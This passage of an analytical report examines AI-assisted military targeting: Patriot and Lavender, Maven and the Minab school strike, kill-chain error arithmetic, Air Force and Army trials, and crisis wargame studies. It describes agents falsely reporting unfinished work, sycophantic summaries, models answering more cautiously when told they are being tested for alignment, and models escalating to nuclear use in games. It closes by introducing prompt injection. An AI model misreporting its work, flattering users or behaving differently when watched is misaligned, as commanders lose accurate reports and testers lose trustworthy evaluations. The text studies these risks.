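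Hawley doubts that this is enough on its own. People are bad at watching for rare events, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### The disputed reports about Lavender

Much less is certain about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza. In an investigation by Yuval Abraham, excerpted by Longreads (2024), one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation also alleged that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, that its list held as many as 37,000 names at one point, and that Israeli intelligence knew it was only 90 percent accurate. Fortune says the sources are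 anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts.

If all these figures were correct and applied to the same list, about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. One person could have reviewed the whole list in roughly 206 hours, but checking each target's sex would have missed every man the system had wrongly identified as a militant. Critics quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argue that such systems exist to expand the number of targets rather than refine the selection, which in the formula would mean deliberately increasing n.

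In its reply to the Guardian, the Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and called its information systems "merely tools for analysts". The Conversation quotes its statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets. That rule is important, but neither it nor one source's account of 20-second examinations establishes how long most analysts took.

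Outside researchers disagree too. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that reviews took seconds was probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision came before any review, when commanders settled how large e could be. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives more weight to the reports of reviews lasting under a minute. It suggests automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue as likely causes. Pressure and fatigue would also affect people working through a long list written by other people.

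### Advice that nobody scrutinises

The Tornado case supports an objection to the distinction between advising and acting: if people accept advice without scrutiny, the advice is already action, and the two differ only in degree. In the formula, when reviewers catch no errors (c = 0), a reviewed system lets through n × e errors, as many as an agent with no reviewer. The label "decision support" is therefore little evidence of a product's safety until someone measures how many errors its users catch.

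Even a careless reviewer imposes some limits. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each proposal can approve at most 1,440 in an eight-hour day, and none outside those hours. An organisation can also tighten the rules for human approval quickly. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they did not launch again during the invasion. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley notes that the order largely took Patriot out of the war, because such missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission.

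### When automatic action is safer

Patriot's ballistic missile problem raises a more serious objection to the comparison of defaults, which assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If a missile is seconds away from a ship, doing nothing may kill the crew, so close-in defence guns can fire by themselves. Hawley, despite his criticisms, accepts near-autonomous operation against an attack with more missiles than people can handle. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

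People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a correct output. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024). *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, their paper, contrasts the Army's approach to Patriot, which favoured the system's judgement, with the Navy's approach to Aegis, which favours the human's, and concludes that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. Misidentifications still happen. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both crew members ejected safely.

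These cases justify automatic action under fairly narrow conditions, when time is very short, waiting is likely to be deadly, and few friendly objects resemble the threat. Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that level of automation reasonable for Safeguard but unsuitable for the crowded, ambiguous airspace in which Patriot operates. Language-model agents are harder to confine to conditions where automatic action has proved safe, because they are more flexible.

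The original argument still holds for actions that are hard to undo and can safely wait for an answer. Drafting an order or changing a target list usually allows more time than stopping a missile. For each kind of tool call, a commander can ask what the software does when the approver doesn't respond. If it holds the request, the agent works like Patriot in semi-automatic mode. If it goes ahead when a timer runs out, the agent is in automatic mode, even if the supplier calls this human approval.

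## Joining the stages of targeting into one automated chain

A commander can decide how software should behave when one request goes unanswered, but targeting involves a long series of requests, because each stage of the kill chain uses the output of the previous one. When people pass results from one stage to the next, they have a chance to notice something odd. They lose that chance when software passes the results instead.

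### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

To find a lorry that carries a missile launcher and moves every few hours, a force collects satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intercepted signals. An agent could run image-recognition software over the pictures, search reports that mention the same area and list candidates, each with a location and a label. The recognition is often poor. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the outlet that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because of camouflage. The handover to the next stage fails if the software identifies a launcher with only 70 percent confidence but passes on the label without that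 figure.

Fixing the target means establishing exactly where and what it is. An agent could request a second sensor's view of the candidate and compare the site with maps, intelligence databases and lists of protected buildings. It would then pass on the target's coordinates and identity. This goes wrong when the second source isn't independent of the first, for instance when a database entry seems to confirm the identification but both came from the same old photograph.

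The tracking stage keeps the target's position up to date. An agent with write access to sensors could steer a drone, predict the launcher's route and raise an alert if the view is lost. It outputs a timestamped position. If the launcher drives under a bridge and a different lorry comes out, the software may continue the track under the launcher's identity, and the next stage then receives what looks like an unbroken record.

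At the target stage, planners combine the track with the available weapons, the rules of engagement and the risk to civilians to produce a proposed strike for a commander to approve. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. A proposal can look complete even when an important check is missing. For example, it may give a civilian estimate of zero for a site that nobody has checked for civilians.

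To engage a target, a person or a system sends the approved strike to a weapon. An agent could do this with a single tool call if its account allowed it, but Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, would then apply. The weapon receives an aim point, and the assessors receive a record of what it fired at and when. An approval can become outdated before it reaches the weapon. For example, a commander may approve a strike on an empty road at 10:00, and a bus may have stopped there by 10:20.

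Assessment uses new images, signals and reports to judge what the strike did. An agent could compare pictures from before and after the strike, write the damage report and recommend a second strike. Its report updates the target record used in the next search. If the weapon hit the wrong building, an assessment that checks only whether that building is gone will record a success.

### Why a chain is more than six tools

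A person who uses six separate tools can remember doubts about one tool's output when using the next, but a linked chain passes on only what fits its data format. Suppose the launcher's identity is 70 percent certain and its location 90 percent certain. If the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 63 percent, but the planner may receive only a named target at a precise coordinate.

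Mismatched data formats can cause problems even when the information is correct. The US Air Force tested targeting with Maven at its Capstone 2025 event and found that it had to align the types of data that the Marines, Army and Air Force were passing through the system, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

A linked chain also lets one bad source affect several stages. An outdated database entry can make a building a candidate target, confirm its identity and supply the reason for striking it, which looks to a reviewer like three separate pieces of evidence.

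Finally, the chain is a loop, so errors can accumulate. If each cycle of assessment corrupts 5 percent of the records that are still correct, and nobody repairs any, about 40 percent will be wrong after ten cycles. Real staffs do correct records, so this is a worst case, but an automated loop needs corrections from outside.

### The arithmetic of linked stages

If each of the six stages works correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that all six work is p⁶.

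| Six-stage chain | Runs with no error |
|---|---|
| Every stage 98% reliable | 89% |
| Every stage 95% reliable | 74% |
| First stage 60% reliable, the other five 95% | 46% |
| Every stage 95% reliable, with a check after each that finds and corrects 80% of errors | 94% |

These figures show how quickly reliability falls when fairly reliable stages are joined in a chain. They are not the shares of strikes that hit the right target, because some errors, such as a faulty assessment, come after the weapon has landed. For the whole chain to be 95 percent reliable, each stage would need to be about 99.1 percent reliable.

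When the stages share data or a model, their errors are no longer independent. If all six stages fail together 5 percent of the time because they rely on the same faulty record, 95 percent of runs contain no error, compared with 74 percent if each stage fails independently at that rate. Fewer runs go wrong, but in those that do, the stages can no longer catch each other's mistakes.

Suppose three stages each judge whether a building is military, and each wrongly calls a civilian building military 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about one civilian building in 8,000. If all three copy the same database, they will all be wrong about one in 20, or 400 times as many. If they judge independently except that they share a record that is wrong about 1 percent of civilian buildings, the chance that all three are wrong is about 80 times what it would be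 with fully independent errors. Three copies of one language model could have the same problem, since they may misread the same image in the same way.

A check between stages helps to the extent that it uses different information from the earlier stages. If each of four stages is 95 percent accurate, about 185 of 1,000 proposed targets will have an error. A check just before engagement that catches 80 percent of these will let 37 through. But if half of the 185 errors come from an outdated record, and the reviewer relies on the same record and so misses all of them, about 111 will get through.

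In a 2025 Air Force experiment, operators worked out their own courses of action without relying on Maven's AI tool, and the teams compared these with the tool's suggestions side by side, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, but it is better because the operators give an independent second opinion.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

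The most informative public experiments are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, software companies and a military team build tools for one part of battle management, and military crews test them in a simulated fight. Some of the tools may not use language models.

DASH 1, in April 2025, tested software to help battle managers decide which actions against something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through similar ones with the new software. Average decision time fell sevenfold and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error", according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), by an Air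 Force public affairs writer. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the round without the software came first.

In DASH 2 that summer, seven teams built tools to match weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, more than anyone could review. Henley also writes that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of its recommendations that were valid from 70 percent to more than 90. At 70 percent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones.

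Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the trial, gave a more cautious account than the press release. He said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans would work (Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)). In his example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. A tired reviewer could easily miss this error because the weapon and the target are each plausible on their own.

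In DASH 3, in September 2025, US, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, of which 48 percent were "viable and tactically valid". The best AI tool was up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of its courses of action were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

The comparison favours the software in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, acknowledged most of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress, and most of these participants had trained for air operations only. The data were unclassified approximations of what participants normally use. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the briefing material so that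 its software could read it. The 97 percent is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 percent describes the human participants in general. Organisers added weather by hand, so the trial was a weak test of what had gone wrong in DASH 2.

The result still has some value, since people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages and people forgot parts of it under pressure. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can execute.

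The Air Force, which is developing the system, also judged which plans were valid. In DASH 2, its research laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance and workload. The wing has the right specialists, but it is part of the same service. The public accounts of DASH 3 don't include the scoring rules or the number of plans behind the percentages, so outsiders can't check the results.

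In May 2026 the Air Force connected several tools in an experiment called MASH. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked weapons or other means of doing it, and the third added supporting forces such as refuelling aircraft. Software called an orchestrator moved data between them. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes the second tool's output as a ranking, which doesn't show whether the top option is good.

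One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still going on, and he gave no error rate. A workflow can be less accurate than any of the tools in it. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the workflow is right 73 percent of the time. A later DASH trial changed the rules of engagement during the scenario and measured each run as it happened, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* also includes no accuracy figures.

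### The Army's command-and-control prototypes

The Army has gone further towards connecting software to real guns. Its Next Generation Command and Control project, NGC2, puts sensor data, maps, logistics and artillery software on shared infrastructure. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado has tested it in exercises since 2025.

In Ivy Sting 2, AI models learned to recognise old vehicle hulks on a firing range as tanks and generate fire orders, according to iHLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype*. This linked the first stage of the chain to the point just before the fifth. Hulks on a range are an easy test, though, because they don't move or hide. The Army says the models nominate targets and the commander decides whether to order a fire mission (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). In the same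 article, the project's data manager warned that storage and computing power are almost unlimited at headquarters but "an entirely different story" in a foxhole. A model that works well in the rear may have to run with less data near the front.

The Ivy Sting 4 exercise added jamming in February 2026, as the division prepared to expand its tests from a battalion to the whole division (Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype*, 2026). By the Ivy Mass exercise in May, targeting data flowed automatically into the artillery software, and a fire support officer sent the mission to the guns (U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*). In July the division faced a dedicated opposing force at Fort Irwin, California. The division's commander said in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that he was proud to have delivered a prototype at division scale.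 None of these accounts reports how often the software proposed the wrong object as a target.

In June the Army chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to lead work on a common data layer for NGC2 units (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). This should reduce the kind of mismatch the Air Force found at Capstone. But more stages of targeting will then depend on the same records, so a wrong entry could spread further.

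### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much harsher test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said AI helped his staff process information while humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

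Reports differ on how many targets the AI chose. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said that the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from a list people have built over decades. Both accounts could be right if the software ranked and packaged sites already on the list.

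On the first day, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall had separated it by 2016. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

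Unnamed officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, drawing on the same Bloomberg report, adds that Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site.

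If these accounts are correct, one wrong source corrupted several stages of targeting at Minab. Staff also seem to have relied on a check between stages when there was none. That is a failure in how people used AI, even if the software worked as its makers had promised.

Albergotti's sources blame people and argue that AI could have prevented the strike, because software that compared old and new satellite images, or even searched the internet, would probably have found the school. This account is closer to Bloomberg's than the headlines suggest, because in both, people left an outdated record in place and no software checked it.

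The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It is also unclear whether Maven raised the school's priority, or whether Central Command did an optional check of the intelligence. More time might not have been enough to catch the error, since staff had missed it in several earlier and presumably calmer reviews.

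The Pentagon could settle some of this by releasing its report. Officials told Bloomberg in October that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The report was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the White House dismissed the body behind it. Without a count of mistaken strikes across the campaign, one terrible error can't show whether AI made targeting more or less accurate overall.

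### Speed, precision and nominal approval

The military case for a faster chain is strongest for targets that move. If a launcher will leave in ten minutes, a plan that takes 16 minutes comes too late. A faster chain can also be more precise, because the weapon arrives before the target has moved and planners can compare more options, including less destructive ones. The trials support the claim about speed much better than the claim about precision, because they scored plans, not the results of strikes.

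In a Bloomberg interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war, while in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. This is a supplier's claim about its own product. Taken literally, it means that planning time fell from at least 50 hours of work per target to between two and a half and five minutes, depending on how long that person's days were. Much of the saving may be clerical, and other people may have reviewed the targets too. But a planner with five minutes per target does not have time to discover that a naval compound has become a school, unless something prompts them to look.

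Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He also thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with military success. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. This weakens any argument that more targets per day are worth extra mistakes, though a slower campaign might have done no better.

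Approval is nominal when the approver has no practical way to find a reason to refuse. A force could test for this by slipping targets it knows to be invalid into exercises and counting how many its officers reject. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, focuses on the last stage of the chain. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", since a force that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

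The Minab compound was a fixed target that had been on file for years, so planners could have used some of the hours that Maven saved to check it again. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a source told Bloomberg that the feature had already found anomalies. It would catch an error like the one at Minab only if it checked targets against a source outside the target database, such as recent imagery or a public map.

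## Unreliable agents in command and intelligence work

The outdated record behind the Minab strike was a human failure. A language model can also put a false record into a military system, even when no enemy has deceived it and it has no goals beyond its orders. Office chatbots make the same errors, but their users usually have time to notice them. In a military headquarters, an agent with write access can turn an error into a target entry or a movement order.

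### Kinds of model error

Models sometimes invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. A model produces a likely continuation of its prompt, which may be false. Suppose an agent summarises six reports about a port, none of which gives the number of patrol boats there. Summaries of this kind usually include a number, so the model writes "four patrol boats", and a planner sends too small an escort. Requiring a source for every figure helps only if somebody checks the source, because the model can cite a real report that doesn't contain the figure.

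A model can also answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. If two officers ask whether an enemy brigade is exercising or preparing to attack, they may get opposite answers, and each may report theirs to a commander as the system's assessment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. On crisis questions, a model's five answers all matched only 43 percent of the time. On 24 percent of these questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something less drastic in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which may explain a little of the disagreement.

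Asking a model the same question several times is an easy way to expose unstable answers, but it doesn't show whether a stable answer is a good one. Gemini was the most consistent model on the crisis questions and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

An agent can lose earlier instructions during a long job. Suppose an operations officer tells an agent at 08:00 to keep heavy vehicles off the northern bridge. By 15:00 the agent has made 300 tool calls, and its software has shortened the history to fit the context window, leaving only a note that the staff discussed routes. The agent drafts a clear, well-formatted order that sends tanks over the bridge. The officer could prevent this by entering the restriction in the route-planning software, which would reject any route that sends heavy vehicles over the bridge, even if the restriction were missing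 from the agent's context.

Models also tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. Suppose a colonel asks an agent to confirm that the enemy is withdrawing. The agent's summary emphasises the lorries driving north and leaves out the artillery that arrived overnight, and the colonel takes it as independent evidence of a withdrawal. Asking for the agent's reasons might not reveal the problem. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research in which models adjusted their answers to users' beliefs and gave explanations that left out cues that had influenced their answers. The colonel would be safer asking what the enemy is doing, without mentioning a withdrawal.

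Finally, an agent may report work that it hasn't completed. If the tool call that sends an order to the last of three companies times out, the model may still end with "Order sent to all three companies", since such jobs normally end that way. Two companies then advance while the third stays put, leaving their flank open. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The surrounding software logs every tool call, so it can check the model's final message against the delivery receipts.

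### Time horizons

Agents fail much more often on long tasks than on short ones. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. Agents are typically several times faster than that when they succeed.

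METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length.

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 80 percent horizon was much shorter, at just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, which relays an account by the business professor Ethan Mollick.

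An 80 percent success rate may be fine for a programmer who can run the code and see whether it works. At that rate, a headquarters that sends 50 orders a day would get 10 of them wrong.

### What the curve implies for 99 percent success

METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, but anyone can extend its curve to get a rough idea. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so it has this form:

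ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(H / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, H is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With H at 16 hours and an 80 percent chance of success at 3 hours, the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, and ln(16/3) is 1.67, so b is about 0.83.

For 99 percent success, the left side is ln 99, or 4.6. Dividing by 0.83 gives about 5.55, so the task must be roughly 257 times shorter than 16 hours, or about 4 minutes long.

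| Chance of success | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | about 68 minutes |
| 95% | about 27 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last three rows extrapolate beyond the two published points. Nobody has measured the 99 percent figure, and it is sensitive to the inputs. If the 80 percent horizon were three and a half hours, the figure would be about 6 minutes. If the 80 percent horizon stayed at three hours but the 50 percent horizon were really 24 hours, the curve would be flatter and the figure would fall to about a minute and a half. A model can therefore get better at very long tasks without becoming more dependable at short ones.

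METR says that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98 percent. The 4-minute figure describes one model in early 2026, and METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow along a similar trend to the others.

METR's curve probably overstates how well agents would do in intelligence work. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas an intelligence estimate depends on background knowledge and has no set of correct answers to check it against. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes people new to the material, and an analyst who has followed one enemy unit for years would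 finish comparable work sooner.

Failures tend to be concentrated in particular tasks, however. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes the model's 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supply office with recurring tasks could find out which ones its agent always completes and assign it only those. An intelligence cell whose questions change every day has less opportunity to do this.

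### Sikka's argument about computation

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the IT services company Infosys, argues that some errors result from how language models compute. Washington Technology contrasted his claim with the Pentagon's plans for Agent Network. If he is right, further training won't remove those errors from an agent that plans air routes or schedules convoys.

The argument comes from *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025). Current language models are transformers, which compare every token in the prompt with every other. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, this takes about N² × d operations, however difficult the prompt is. One small Llama model performs about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt is a question about renewable energy or an equation to solve.

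Some tasks need more steps than that. Sikka and Sikka therefore conclude that a model given a task of size n that needs n³ steps or more, where n is less than N, will "unavoidably hallucinate". They add that a second agent often can't check the first one's work. In their example, checking a claim to have found the shortest route through 20 cities could require comparing about 10¹⁷ routes.

The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. Because n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N² × d only if n is greater than d, which is in the thousands for many current models. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices by the ordinary method takes a million multiplications, far fewer than the 109 billion operations the Llama model performs on one short sentence, so a model that gets the product wrong isn't short of raw computation. Sikka and Sikka also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model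 reached it without doing the required work, which makes their claim hard to refute by testing.

Tasks that grow exponentially are a more serious problem, since 37 yes-or-no choices already have about 137 billion combinations. But the limit applies to each token the model produces, and reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Each token adds a round of computation that can use the results so far. Sikka and Sikka reply that the basic operation remains the same, but a long calculation can often be split into easy steps, as people do on paper. They also reply that models are allowed far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This is correct for some very large problems, but these also defeat human staff and ordinary computers.

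Tools weaken the argument further, because an agent can call a route-planning program instead of finding the shortest route inside the model. A standard method that stores partial results solves the 20-city problem in roughly 420 million steps, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. A convoy commander usually needs to know that the bridges can bear the load and the fuel will last, rather than have proof that the route is the shortest possible. A program can check the bridges and fuel by going through the route once. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and they point to systems that combine models with more rigorous methods, including those of Vishal Sikka's company, Vianai.

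An agent with a good route planner can still type in the wrong weight for a tank, or make up a route without calling the planner. Computational limits don't explain these mistakes. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a related proof and acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover hallucinations on problems a model can solve. The invented patrol boats are an example of such a hallucination, since copying a number from a report, or noticing that there isn't one, takes very little computation.

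### Crisis simulations

A program can check a planned route, but it may not be able to check a decision about whether to fire on an approaching boat. Researchers have therefore put models into simulated crises to see what they recommend.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each run, one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Every day, each country picked from 27 actions ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. The model that escalated most was the only one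 not trained on human feedback. All five models are now long out of date.

That study had no human players for comparison. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to respond to a fictional US–China crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams with similar backgrounds. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled people less. With only 48 human teams, the test could have missed some real differences between the models and the experts.

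The president's three priorities in the briefing were to protect US service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. When the researchers added this list to GPT-3.5's instructions, the model fired on Chinese vessels more often. In the simulated debates, the players hardly disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A staff that used a model in place of a sceptical colleague might get little scepticism from it.

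In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulates accidents escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

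GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The rules also rewarded aggression, since the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory.

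Jensen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by collecting about 380,000 answers to scenarios written by experts. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of crisis answers, far less than Payne's results might suggest, but recommended threatening it in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. They chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, but the study can't show how much because it has no human answers for comparison.

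A model's advice can change with the language of the prompt, which is hard to defend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same scenario in four languages. In one version, the model's side was already winning and its opponent could not retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language. Allied officers who asked the same model the same question in their own languages could therefore receive opposite recommendations.

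### Whether games predict deployed behaviour

A model may treat a wargame as a game, so its choices may not show how it would act in a real conflict. Its training text includes thrillers and strategy games as well as staff manuals, and its simulated missile launches kill no one. Payne accepts that his scenarios are artificial and says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Touchent used a board-game framing partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A game framing can therefore elicit recommendations that the same model would refuse to give if asked directly.

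Tests can also make models look safer than they are. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence cut average willingness from about 21 to 7, and every model's score fell. The likelihood of victory also had less influence on the answers to these prompts. If an armed force relied on an openly labelled safety test, its model could be less cautious in the field than in the test.

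The comparisons between conditions in these studies are therefore stronger results than the overall rates of escalation. A deadline can be a good reason to change a plan, but repeating a question or asking it in another language can't be. If either of these changes a model's advice in a game, the burden is on the supplier to show that it wouldn't change the model's advice in a headquarters.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that alarm about models escalating conflicts is premature because users can control this tendency. They reran a version of the 14-day wargame with a small Mistral model. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by up to 48 percent. These are large effects for such simple changes, but they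 come from one model in one scenario. The researchers also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model could get a low escalation score by always advising surrender.

The same experiment shows that an agent's instructions and settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Jensen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test the system as configured, with its own prompts, documents and tools. A headquarters could start by giving its agent 20 slightly reworded versions of the same situation report and counting how often the recommended order changes.

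## Instructions planted in what an agent reads

If rewording a situation report can change an agent's advice, an enemy who writes part of the report can change that advice deliberately. The enemy can also insert instructions for the agent to follow, an attack called prompt injection. Intelligence work is especially vulnerable because much of its raw material comes from the enemy.

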